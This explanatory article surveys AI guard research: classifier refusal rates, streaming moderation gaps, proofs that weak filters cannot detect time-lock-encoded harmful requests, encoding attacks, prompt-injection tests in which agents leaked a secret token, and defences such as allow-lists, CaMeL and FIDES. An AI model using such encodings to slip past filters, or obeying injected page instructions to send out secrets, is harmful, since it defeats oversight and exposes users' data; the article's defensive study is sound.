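The one attack that counted against the final system took its author 30 hours to develop and did not get all eight questions answered in sufficient detail. Cunningham and colleagues don't describe how it worked. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade during its bounty programme either, but experts outside the programme later found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The same could still happen to the final system, despite its 1,736 hours of red-teaming.

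Anthropic describes the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system. The baseline is the 2025 figure of 0.38 percentage points, which came from 19 conversations and a different list of rules. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the 2025 design on production traffic, it refused 0.073%, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. The final system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it.

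The 0.05% comes from a *shadow deployment* in December 2025, in which the classifiers ran on real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but their outputs had no effect. Anthropic's post calls it a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the figure in the paper counts all flagged queries. Some of those were presumably harmful, so the rate for harmless queries should be a little lower.

### Text that arrives before its verdict

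Chatbots usually *stream* their answers, showing text as the model writes it. People like this because they can start reading at once. But once someone has read a sentence, a classifier's verdict on it comes too late. A developer has three options.

The guard holds the whole answer and reads it before the user gets any of it. Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, works this way when an application doesn't ask for streaming. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a blocked answer then returns no content, except in rare cases when part of a long answer gets out.

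**Releasing checked chunks.** The service collects a chunk of text, checks it, releases it and then collects the next. This is the default for streaming on Azure and for Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* calls it synchronous mode.

**Checking alongside delivery.** The service sends text immediately, checks it in the background, and blocks the rest if the guard finds a violation. Microsoft and Amazon both offer this as an option called asynchronous. On Azure, the signal to stop arrives within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, according to Microsoft's *Content streaming*. Amazon's asynchronous mode can't mask personal data, such as a phone number, probably because the user may already have received it.

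Microsoft suggests the asynchronous mode for uses such as internal development tools, and advises developers who choose it to remove offending text from the screen when the signal arrives. Removing the text is worthwhile if it is an insult, but does little against someone who wanted it, because a simple script can save every word as it arrives. In Microsoft's own sample, a user asks for the lyrics of a Beatles song, and the service has already sent all 991 characters covered by the notice that stops the answer.

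A bug in Anthropic's first bounty programme shows that smaller leaks also matter. The software sent up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the output. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 500 characters, half of what Azure's asynchronous mode permits by design. This made one report look like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic found the bug.

Even without a bug, a classifier that reads an answer as it is generated may react too late. Sharma and colleagues cut off each blocked answer where their output classifier would have stopped it, and another model judged the part the user would have seen. In 117 of 10,000 attacks, that part already contained harmful information. Many evaluations miss this kind of failure. For example, when Cunningham and colleagues compared probes on a stored set of attacks, they counted a flag at any point in the answer as a successful defence,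 which they acknowledge may underestimate the attackers' success.

### A 600-token answer

Suppose a model writes an answer of 600 tokens, about the average in the Claude.ai sample that Sharma and colleagues used. At 50 tokens a second, the answer takes 12 seconds and runs to about 2,400 characters. Each check takes 0.1 seconds, the upper end of Microsoft's estimate for its guardrails, while the model keeps writing. The first 300 tokens are harmless and the rest are forbidden.

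The chunks here are 50 tokens long, as in the example in Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, which documents a product that connects applications to Amazon's guardrails. The last column covers a passage that starts innocently, so the guard needs 80 tokens of it to detect the problem.

| Method | First text appears after | Forbidden tokens shown if the guard reacts at once | If it needs 80 tokens |
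|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer | 12.1 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| Release chunks of 50 tokens | 1.1 seconds | 0 | 50 |
| Check alongside delivery | 0.02 seconds | Up to 250 | Up to 300, the entire passage |

The figures for the last method use Azure's limit of 1,000 characters, or about 250 tokens. A fast guard would usually do better, but a developer can rely only on the limit.

Releasing the answer in chunks looks like the best compromise for a chatbot. The reader waits about a second at the start, and the answer finishes no later than if the service had held it back. This doesn't guarantee safety, though, because the service releases the seventh chunk before the guard has enough text to flag the answer.

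Smaller chunks let more forbidden text out before the guard can recognise it. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* gives a default interval of 50 characters, or about 12 tokens, for Bedrock's agents. The first text would then appear after a third of a second, but about 75 forbidden tokens would get out before the guard had the 80 it needs. Both figures assume that the guard rereads the answer from the beginning with each new chunk. A guard that reads each chunk alone might never recognise the passage, for the same reason that an output classifier can miss a harmful answer when it doesn't see the question.

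Checking a growing answer twelve times means reading 3,900 tokens in total, compared with 600 for one check at the end. An exchange classifier must also take account of the question, which averaged about 19,000 tokens in the same sample. Rereading the question at every check would bring the total to about 232,000 tokens per answer. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by *caching*, which means storing the classifier's results for text it has already processed, so each check only has to process the new part.

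The choice is easier when software acts on the answer. If an assistant writes a calendar entry, for example, nobody watches the words appear, and the calendar can't use half an entry. A tool call of 40 tokens takes 0.8 seconds to write, and holding it for a check adds only a tenth of a second. An application therefore has little reason to run tool calls in asynchronous mode, even if it streams its conversation.

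Holding text also helps only if the check takes place. According to Microsoft's documentation, if the content filter is down or too slow, the request still completes, unfiltered, with an error message in the accompanying data. An application that ignores this message will treat unchecked text as approved. Staying available may be worth that risk for a chatbot that helps with homework, but a system that pays bills should stop and wait for the check.

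### Other companies' users

One objection to Anthropic's refusal rates is that they cover only Anthropic's users and a few forbidden subjects. Most people who talk to Claude never mention anything close to a chemical weapon, so a classifier can wrongly refuse many harmless chemistry questions and still have a low overall refusal rate.

The 2025 paper supports the objection. The version that raised the overall refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points blocked 3.4% of chemistry conversations, on top of the 3.6% that Claude refused by itself. It also wrongly flagged 26% of a set of difficult but harmless graduate-level chemistry questions. A tutoring company with 10,000 chemistry conversations a day might expect 38 extra refusals a day based on the overall figure, but get 340.

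The choice of subjects also affects the false-positive rate. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to rules covering the bounty programme's subjects, which went beyond chemical weapons, the rate on Claude.ai was about 1.74%.

Neither problem seems permanent, however. The 2026 system covers all four kinds of weapon and flags only 0.05% of traffic. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer mistakes on chemistry questions while catching the same share of attacks. But Cunningham and colleagues publish no refusal rate for chemists, and they report that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. A university laboratory should therefore not count on having only 0.05% of its requests flagged.

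The objection is harder to answer for other kinds of policy. Weapons chemistry has a fairly clear boundary, and international treaties list the chemicals, but whether a message is harassment often depends on who sends it to whom, which may not appear in the exchange. A sender's authority may not appear there either, so an exchange classifier would not have been enough to stop the order to Bankrbot.

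A company can measure its own refusal rate by running a similar shadow deployment, which flags conversations without refusing any. This takes a lot of traffic. At a rate of 0.05%, 5,000 conversations would produce two or three flags, and about 100,000 would produce 50. Someone then has to read the flagged conversations to find out how many were harmless.

Other companies may not get the same running cost either. A probe needs access to the model's internal activity. A company has that access if it runs an open-weight model on its own machines, but usually not if it rents a model from a provider. It would then have to use something like the two-stage cascade, which costs about eight times as much to run as the final system.

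## Encodings the checker cannot read: a proof and a laboratory test

Without a probe, a company has to rely on guards that judge the text going in and coming out. These guards tend to be much smaller than the models behind them, because users have to wait for the guard as well as the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, an attacker can write harmful requests that no guard much weaker than the model can distinguish from harmless ones, however well the guard is trained.

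### A message that takes time to open

The proof relies on *time-lock puzzles*, which the cryptographers Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996 as a way to keep a message unreadable until a later time. Such a puzzle is quick to make, but solving it takes a long chain of steps. Adding more computers doesn't help because each step needs the result of the one before.

Their design uses repeated squaring. The maker multiplies two secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and picks a starting number r. The solution is

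s = r^(2^t) mod n,

which means squaring r t times in a row and keeping only the remainder after division by n. Someone who knows only n, r and t has to do all t squarings. The maker also knows the primes and can take a shortcut, first computing e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1) and then s = r^e mod n.

In a small example, p = 7, q = 11, n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. Starting from 2, the solver squares ten times modulo 77 and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 60, finds a remainder of 4, and computes 2^4 = 16. In a real puzzle, t might be a billion, but the maker would need only a few thousand multiplications. The maker can then use the result, s, as a key to encrypt a message.

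### How the proof works

The proof has four parties:

| Party | Role | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Honest users | Write harmless prompts in many different ways | Short |
| Attacker | Writes prompts that conceal a harmful request | Short |
| Guard | Blocks harmful prompts but must pass nearly all honest ones | Well under t^ε |
| Model | Answers whatever the guard passes | About t per token |

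Here ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If ε were one half and the model could take a trillion steps, the proof would cover guards that take far fewer than a million steps. The guard's developers may send the model as many test prompts as they like, but they can't look inside it.

An attack then goes as follows:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle and encrypts a harmful request with its solution. To anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, the result looks like random digits.
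2. A program that imitates honest users writes an ordinary prompt, perhaps about planning a staff lunch. Such programs draw random numbers to choose between possible next words, and this one uses the attacker's digits instead.
3. The guard reads the prompt and passes it.
4. The model works back from the words to the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

The guard can't do better, because this prompt differs from a harmless one only in that its digits come from a puzzle instead of a random source. To detect the difference, the guard would have to distinguish a puzzle from random digits in far fewer steps than solving the puzzle requires, and the proof assumes nobody can do that.

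Step 4 works only if every digit can be recovered from the words. Ordinary sampling loses some of them. If a word has a three-in-four chance of coming next, for example, three of the four possible pairs of binary digits lead to it, and the word doesn't show which pair the program drew. Ball and colleagues' method carries the leftover uncertainty into the choice of the next words, so no digits are lost. An honest prompt also yields digits, but these almost never decrypt to a harmful request, so the model almost always answers normally.

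Honest prompts must vary enough to encode the digits. If a service accepted only ten fixed questions, a guard could compare each prompt with the list.

The cryptographic assumptions are standard but unproven. Nobody has proved that repeated squaring has no shortcut, and a large quantum computer could find the primes. Newer puzzles rest on a different problem that cryptographers expect to be hard for quantum computers. The conference version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), also assumes *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

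The 2025 version includes two stronger results that cover guards with more computing power than the model. Both results require the model to help the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by publishing a key that anyone can use to encrypt requests to it. A sabotaged model might do this, but developers have no reason to build it into an ordinary product.

### Do real systems fit the premises?

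Real guards are weaker than the models they protect. Ball and colleagues point out that Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters and that leading models are much larger. But the difference in reasoning matters more here than the difference in size, because a time-lock puzzle depends on the number of steps, and a larger model mostly does more work at each step. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes filters as making fast decisions from a shallow analysis, while the model may reason at length. A guard that replies with a single word runs once after reading the prompt, while a model that reasons for 10,000 tokens runs 10,000 times in sequence.

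The premise about the model is harder to accept. Ball and colleagues show that for every model someone could build a modified version that solves hidden puzzles, not that any existing model does. In *Lecture 18* (2026), their notes on an MIT lecture by Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald state that the theorem does not make an arbitrary deployed model breakable. The title of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore overstates the result. A company that guards one honestly trained model might still find a filter that works for it. The theorem is a more serious obstacle for a regulator who wants one outside filter to make any company's model safe without inspecting the model.

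Still, capable models decode text when instructed to, which makes them behave a little like the modified model in the proof. Quanta Magazine describes an October 2025 attack, inspired by the proof, in which researchers hid requests in a puzzle that the models could solve but their filters could not. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok all gave forbidden answers.

The 2026 version of the proof adds a test of two small guards on 1,097 known attack prompts. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of them as written and 66–88% when encoded, depending on the encoding. Google's ShieldGemma let through 79% as written and 78–92% when encoded. These figures count prompts that got past the guard, whether or not a model would then have given a harmful answer. They are weak evidence for the theorem, because ordinary software can undo such simple codes almost instantly. The guards failed because they had no decoder, which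 a developer could add. A guard with a decoder would still need far more time to solve a true time-lock puzzle.

The theorem does not cover a guard as powerful as the model. Marinov and Fitzgerald set that case aside because a company with such a guard could use it in place of the model, and because the guard would need aligning too. Neither reason is decisive. A company may trust a model to restate a request in plain words without trusting it to answer every request. Zhang and colleagues used the target model as a decoder in this way, although their results show that equal power does not guarantee success.

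### When code does the decoding

The proof assumes that the guard checks the request before it reaches the model, and that the model does the decoding. It does not cover a check placed after the decoding, when the request is in plain text and even a weak guard can read it. A developer can add such a check only if the plain text appears somewhere outside the model.

Many chatbots can write and run small programs. In August 2026, Paganini reported in *Zero-Click Grok Chat History Theft* that instructions that input filters could not read had become readable inside a chatbot's own code runtime.

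The design rule is to treat the output of any code a model runs as new untrusted input. Developers can easily overlook this because the model wrote the code and the company's own computer ran it, so the output seems to come from inside the system. Suppose the caterer sends a password-protected spreadsheet with the password in the email, and the assistant writes code to open it. The guard on incoming mail has scanned the spreadsheet only in encrypted form, so the text the code prints is unchecked content from the caterer.

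Under this rule, the system sends the printed text through the same gate as a new message and gives it no more authority than the caterer had. The system should also restrict what the code can do while it runs, because a program that contacts another computer can cause harm before it prints anything.

Screening code output can interrupt legitimate work. A coding assistant may run hundreds of programs in an afternoon, and a guard that wrongly blocks one output in a thousand would interrupt a session of 500 runs about 40% of the time, if its errors are independent. A developer could skip the guard when a program returns only a number in a fixed range, since such a number has little room for instructions. Screening code output also doesn't catch text that the model decodes in its own reasoning. In that case, the next chance to catch the request is in the model's answer.

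### What is proved about answers

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, had already argued that no filter can reliably judge an answer by its meaning. They start from the idea that a forbidden text stays forbidden after a reversible transformation, such as encryption, if the reader can undo it. Suppose a filter permits some answers and forbids others:

1. Take any permitted answer x and any forbidden answer y.
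2. Some reversible transformation g turns y into x, so g(y) = x.
3. If the model can apply g and the user can undo it, the user who receives x has received y.
4. The filter doesn't know which transformations the user can undo, so it has to forbid x as well.

Because this applies to every permitted answer, the filter must permit everything or nothing.

The argument holds only if the model can carry out any transformation it is told to. Language models make mistakes at this, but Glukhov and colleagues note that a model with a code interpreter could do it. Step 4 is more questionable, because it treats the mere possibility of a hidden meaning as a reason to block text. A filter that followed it would block "The delivery is on the 11th", since two people could have agreed that the sentence stands for something else. A user whose private rule turns that one sentence into a full chemical procedure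 also already has the procedure, because the rule contains it. A general-purpose cipher doesn't contain the procedure, but its output usually looks like gibberish, which a filter can refuse.

Glukhov and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which a filter permits only two answers, yet a user could still extract a forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a text of 2,400 characters would take 19,200 requests, so a limit on requests per user would make this very slow. They recommend ordinary security measures, such as access controls and user monitoring. A provider could also restrict the model to answers approved in advance, but this would make it much less useful.

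The paper's impossibility result covers only filters on the output. The paper states that the result doesn't cover input filters or methods that use the question and answer together, such as Anthropic's exchange classifier. For input filters, it argues instead that no general procedure can determine what every possible program will do, so a filter can't always predict the effect of instructions written as a program. It acknowledges that this second result strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory.

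Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about answers that is stronger in some ways. It applies even if the filter reads both the question and the answer and has more computing power than the model. The user and the model share no secret, and the answer looks like ordinary text. The theorem shows that for every model there is another model of similar speed, and a measure of harm, for which no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful answers from the original model's safe ones.

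The theorem depends on its measure of harm, which represents what happens in the world after someone uses the answer. Computing that measure may take far longer than either the filter or the model can run. The paper's example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain kinds of clients. The paper acknowledges that output filters are trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem doesn't apply to plain instructions for making a chemical weapon. In the construction, someone also has to solve the puzzle before the hidden content can do any damage, and in the strictest version that takes longer than any efficient filter could run.

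### A secret that must not leave

A filter on an agent's actions can sometimes avoid judging meaning. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, tested this with an agent that had to summarise a web page while holding a secret token. The agent's instructions allowed it to send the token only to one trusted computer. The attacker controlled only the page and tried to make the agent send the token elsewhere or reveal it in its reply. The token was synthetic and the tools only recorded what the agent tried to do, so no real secret could leak. Each trial compared a clean page with a poisoned one, and the attack counted as successful only if the agent leaked the token on the poisoned page but not on the clean one.

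Most of the experiments used gpt-4o, an older OpenAI model. It ignored all ten kinds of plainly worded attack, but when the page presented the same transfer as a routine part of the task, the agent leaked the token in 40% of trials.

Rahman and Kim then changed the page to request the token in altered form, and checked the agent's outgoing messages with one of two guards. The simpler guard searched for the token exactly as written. The other first removed separators and undid a list of encodings, similar to a guard with a limited set of decoded views. The table shows how often the token leaked.

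| Forms of the token | No guard | Plain text match | Normalising guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text and five anticipated encodings | 56.7% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Three held-out encodings | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The plain text match stopped only the unencoded copies. The normalising guard stopped every form it had been written to recognise, but none of the leaks in the held-out set. The 33.3% is an average over three encodings. One leaked the token in all 20 trials and the other two never did, even without a guard, so an attacker who could try all three would have succeeded every time.

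One of the two harmless encodings failed because gpt-4o couldn't produce it correctly. A more capable model probably could, so this guard may become weaker when a company upgrades the model behind it.

Some checks on content worked. Rahman and Kim asked a separate model to look for instructions to disclose or encode a secret. It flagged all 80 poisoned pages in the main set, with no false alarms on clean pages, and all 30 pages that asked for a held-out encoding. However, those pages stated their requests in readable language, and the detector had been told exactly what kind of request to look for. Telling the agent never to transmit the token "in any form" also reduced leaks from 32% to zero, but the leak rate was 49% under a policy that listed specific behaviours without that phrase.

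### Checks on the destination

Rahman and Kim built a second agent on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, to compare defences. This agent's results can't be compared directly with those for gpt-4o.

| Defence | Leaks under reworded attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| Separate channel for the untrusted page | 38.8% |
| SecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions | 32.5% |
| Destination allow-list | 0% |
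| Separate planner and reader | 0% |

Each of the first three figures comes from a single run, so their order is uncertain, but none is close to zero. SecAlign resisted a standard injection in all 20 trials of a control test, which suggests that Rahman and Kim had set it up correctly and that its training didn't carry over from standard injections to this attack.

The *destination allow-list* blocks any message to a computer that isn't on a list. If d is the destination, x the content and A the list, then

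G(d, x) = pass if d is in A, and block otherwise.

The content doesn't affect the result, so for every transformation T,

G(d, T(x)) = G(d, x).

A check on the destination automatically gives the same verdict if the token is encoded or split across several messages, or if the request is reworded. A filter that judged meaning would have to give the same verdict on a text and on every encoding of it, which Glukhov and colleagues showed to be unattainable.

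The split between planner and reader, a simple version of the design called CaMeL, keeps the secret token away from the part of the agent that reads the page. That part can't send the token in any encoding because it doesn't have the token.

Both zeros follow largely from the design. Rahman and Kim define a leak through a tool as sending the token to an untrusted computer, and the allow-list blocks exactly that. For the split, they report no leaks in 100 trials with plainly worded attacks but elsewhere mention one slip by the planner in 100, so the split's zero may not be exact. Neither defence showed an advantage on the held-out encodings, because the undefended Llama agent didn't leak the token on those either.

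The split kept 90% utility, meaning the summary named the page's main people or things in nine of ten runs on clean pages. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 60% to 98%. A summary is also an easy case, since the planner can choose its action without knowing what the page contains. The agent took only one step, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an agent tries again after a refusal.

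The system must check the allow-list against the computer that the network software will actually contact, because a program can misread an address, as the fast-uri flaw showed. If a trusted computer redirects the message, the system must check the new destination too. The entries also need to be chosen carefully, since a file-sharing site on the list could pass the token to anyone with an account there.

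### When destinations must stay open

A payroll assistant may need to contact only a bank and a tax office, so an allow-list barely restricts it. An assistant that answers customers' emails has to write to new addresses. If it sends 200 emails a day and a tenth go to new addresses, a strict allow-list blocks 20 legitimate emails a day. Asking an employee to approve each new address would let those emails through, but after a few weeks the employee may approve them without looking.

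A list is even less useful for a research assistant, which has to visit whatever sites a search returns. A page request alone can leak data, because the address can contain the token. The simplest remedy is to keep secrets from any agent that browses freely. A company could instead give the token to a separate program that contacts the trusted computer.

If the agent must have both the secret and open destinations, Rahman and Kim recommend *taint tracking*, which marks a secret when it enters the system and blocks any output derived from it, whatever its form. The checker then doesn't need to recognise encodings, but a company can't add taint tracking from outside a finished product. It is also difficult inside a language model, where every word of the input can influence every word of the output. To be safe, a tracker would have to mark everything the model writes after reading the secret,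 including a harmless summary of a web page.

Checking where the output goes doesn't help when a chatbot answers questions. The person who asks for a forbidden procedure is also the answer's authorized recipient, so the guard has to judge the content.

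## CaMeL: keeping untrusted text away from the model that acts

In computer security, quarantine can mean temporary or permanent isolation. A mail server may quarantine a suspicious message until a scanner or a person clears it, then deliver it as usual. Other systems isolate content permanently. They can copy, summarise or forward it, but never give it to anything that could treat it as an instruction.

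In both cases, *quarantine* keeps content where it can't trigger any action until it meets a stated condition for release. A hold releases the whole message, so a guard that can't read an encoding will let the attack out. Isolation doesn't depend on recognising attacks, so it works the same whether or not a guard can read the encoding. It releases at most a few values from the message, such as a date. Rahman and Kim tested a simple version of isolation, with a planner and a reader.

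### Two models and a controller

The design goes back to the programmer who gave prompt injection its name. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, divided an assistant into three parts:

- A *privileged model* takes the user's request and decides which tools to use. It never reads untrusted text.
- A *quarantined model* reads untrusted text but has no tools. The designer assumes that an attacker may take control of it at any moment.
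- A *controller*, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and stores their results in variables.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The controller fetches the email, stores it as VAR1 and passes only that name to the privileged model. The privileged model outputs an instruction to summarize VAR1, so the controller sends the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2. The privileged model then outputs an instruction to display VAR2. The user reads the summary, but the privileged model, which has the tools, handles the email and the summary only by their variable names.

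Willison called this solution "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because one programming mistake that shows the text to the privileged model defeats it. He also missed that the pattern protects the choice of actions but not the values those actions use. If the quarantined model looks up an email address in a poisoned file, the assistant can carry out the right steps but send the result to the wrong person.

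Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out this flaw in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and proposed CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", to fix it.

### Sending Bob a document

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, goes through the paper's main example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address. CaMeL handles the request like this:

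1. The privileged model reads the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program finds the notes, extracts the name and the address, fetches the document and emails it.
2. An interpreter runs the program. To extract the address, it gives the notes to the quarantined model and requires an answer in the form of an email address.
3. The interpreter attaches a provenance label to every value. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the label records the value's sources and who may read it.
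4. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

When the program computes a value z from x and y, the new label has to cover both:

sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Anyone who could have influenced x or y could have influenced z, and only people who may read both may read z. Suppose the user shares the notes with Bob and a colleague, Carol, but shares the document only with Bob. The labels are then:

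| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting notes | Notes file | User, Bob, Carol |
| Document name | Notes file | User, Bob, Carol |
| Email address | Notes file | User, Bob, Carol |
| Document | Notes file, user's drive | User, Bob |

The notes file counts as a source of the document because it determined which document the program fetched. A sensible email policy requires every recipient to have permission to read the email's contents. Bob has permission to read the document, so the interpreter sends it.

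Suppose an outsider adds text to the notes that makes the quarantined model return the outsider's address as Bob's. This is a valid email address, so it passes the type check. The program doesn't change, because the privileged model wrote it without reading the notes. But when the interpreter reaches the last line, it finds that the outsider isn't permitted to read the document, so it blocks the email or asks the user to approve it.

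The address's label doesn't reveal the attack, because Bob's real address would have come from the same file and had the same label. A policy that accepted only recipients from trusted sources would block both. The two addresses differ here because only Bob's is on the document's list of readers, which nobody can change by editing the notes. If the user had not yet shared the document with Bob, the legitimate request would also have led to a question. An outsider who changed the document's name instead of the address could still make the assistant send Bob the wrong file, if Bob was allowed to read it.

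Decoding doesn't weaken these protections. If the notes contain Base64 and the program decodes it, the result keeps the notes' label regardless of its content. CaMeL thus enforces in software the role gate that Bankrbot lacked.

### Conditions for release

A quarantined value is of little use if it can never leave its variable. A tool may need it as an argument, or the privileged model may have to see it to choose the next step. The designer therefore has to decide what a value must satisfy first:

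| Condition | Example | What a planted value can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Type | The answer must be an email address | Name any valid address |
| Permitted range | A meeting must fall within the next 60 days | Move the meeting to another day in that period |
| Allow-list | The recipient must be in the company directory | Send the message to the wrong colleague |
| Policy on labels | The recipient may already read the document | Send a different document that the recipient may read |
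| Human review | The user confirms the recipient and the document | Get through if the user doesn't look closely |

A type check is useful mainly because it limits how much information a value can carry. A value with N possible settings carries at most log₂ N bits, so a yes or no carries at most 1 bit and a date within the next 60 days about 6. A text of 200 characters, each drawn from 95 letters, digits and symbols, can carry about 1,300 bits, which is enough for an instruction to forward the inbox. That instruction is also a valid string, so checking that the answer is a string doesn't block it. If the privileged model reads it, the attacker's text has reached the model that the quarantine was supposed to protect.

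In Willison's original proposal, the quarantined model could already pass on a choice from a fixed set of categories. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which includes this kind of restriction in the labels it attaches to data. The labels rank yes/no answers below choices from a fixed list, and those choices below free text, so a policy can allow an untrusted yes/no answer where it would block untrusted free text. For example, a user might ask the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The quarantined model returns to the planner only whether there is a request. If there is, it extracts the details into a variable that goes straight to the calendar tool.

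*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) lets developers choose from a list of permitted types, including floating-point numbers, and lets the quarantined model return several values at once. The number of values needs a limit, because a long list of numbers can spell out a sentence, one number per letter, and a capable model may well be able to read it.

A narrow type stops an attacker from writing a new instruction, but even a yes-or-no value can do damage. If a payment depends on the answer to "Is this invoice approved?", a false "yes" could send money to a thief. The designer still has to consider what harm the worst permitted value could cause.

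### What CaMeL costs

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel service and Slack workspace. The attacks are in the data that the system's tools return. According to the CaMeL paper, the design "effectively solves" this benchmark. Later tests by other researchers support that claim for blocking attacks, but much less for completing tasks.

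*SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on the whole benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. SecureClaw, a rival design that lets the model choose each step based on the previous result, completed 59.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, help explain the loss. They ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its policies on and off. Some attacked runs didn't finish, so the last column counts only those that did.

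| Model and setting | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, policies off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2, policies on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policies off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policies on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Switching the policies on cut the number of completed tasks almost in half and seems to have added little protection, because separating the two models had already stopped all but five attacks. But this result reflects the benchmark as much as the policies, because in about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool that the user's task doesn't involve, so the program never calls it. Attacks that only change a value, like the address in Bob's case, are harder to stop. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, found that planted data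 got past existing agent defences in up to 50% of attempts, while planted instructions almost never did. They conclude that separating the models doesn't prevent such attacks, but tracking labels can if the policies are detailed enough.

CaMeL also uses more computing, which makes it more expensive to run. With GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as without a defence, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

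Part of the extra work arises because CaMeL's privileged model has to write code for tool results it will never see, whereas an ordinary agent looks at a result before deciding how to use it. Developers therefore have to document the exact format of everything each tool returns. The problem is worse when an agent operates a computer through its screen, because the program must allow for every screen that might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), these long plans accounted for most of the basic system's token cost. Running 17 tasks cost $5.40 with the basic system and $11.57 with a redundancy check added.

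CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL without policies on 112 multi-step professional tasks. The share completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Better models will probably continue to reduce the loss that comes from planning without seeing untrusted text. But they can't complete a task that a policy forbids, which explains why two quite different models both completed 18 of 48 tasks.

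### FIDES hides only what it has to

FIDES keeps the usual agent loop, in which the agent calls a tool, looks at the result and then chooses the next step. It labels the whole conversation as well as each value. When part of a tool's result has a more restrictive label than the conversation, FIDES stores that part in a variable and shows the planner the rest. For example, the planner might see an email's arrival time and a variable name in place of its body.

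If the planner needs the body, it can send a question to a quarantined model or open the variable that holds it. Opening the variable makes the conversation untrusted, and the policy then blocks consequential actions such as payments. CaMeL's planner can't open variables, because it finishes writing its program before any tool runs.

Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with an unprotected agent and with one that checks labels but hides nothing. All three used GPT-4o. The table shows the share of tasks each completed when there was no attack.

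| Setting | No protection | Label checks only | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Of the attacks, 152 succeeded against the unprotected agent and none against the two agents with label checks. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted a few more successes for each agent, but Costa and colleagues read those cases and rejected them. With FIDES's checks switched off, 21 attacks succeeded, because nothing stopped the planner from reading a variable's contents and following the instructions in them.

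Hiding text helped everywhere except in travel. The policy there lets many tools run on untrusted text, so the variables only made the work more confusing. OpenAI's o1, which is trained to reason at length, handled the variables better and raised the travel result from 41% to 68%.

### Labels that spread

Label checks alone perform poorly because of how labels are combined. One untrusted message makes the whole conversation untrusted, and later trusted messages don't change that. An assistant that reads a stranger's Slack message in the morning could spend the rest of the day without permission to create calendar entries.

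Labeling smaller units of data reduces the spread of labels, which is why FIDES labels the fields of an email separately. But some of the spread is correct. If an assistant pays the account number on an emailed invoice, the sender has influenced the payment, and the label should show that.

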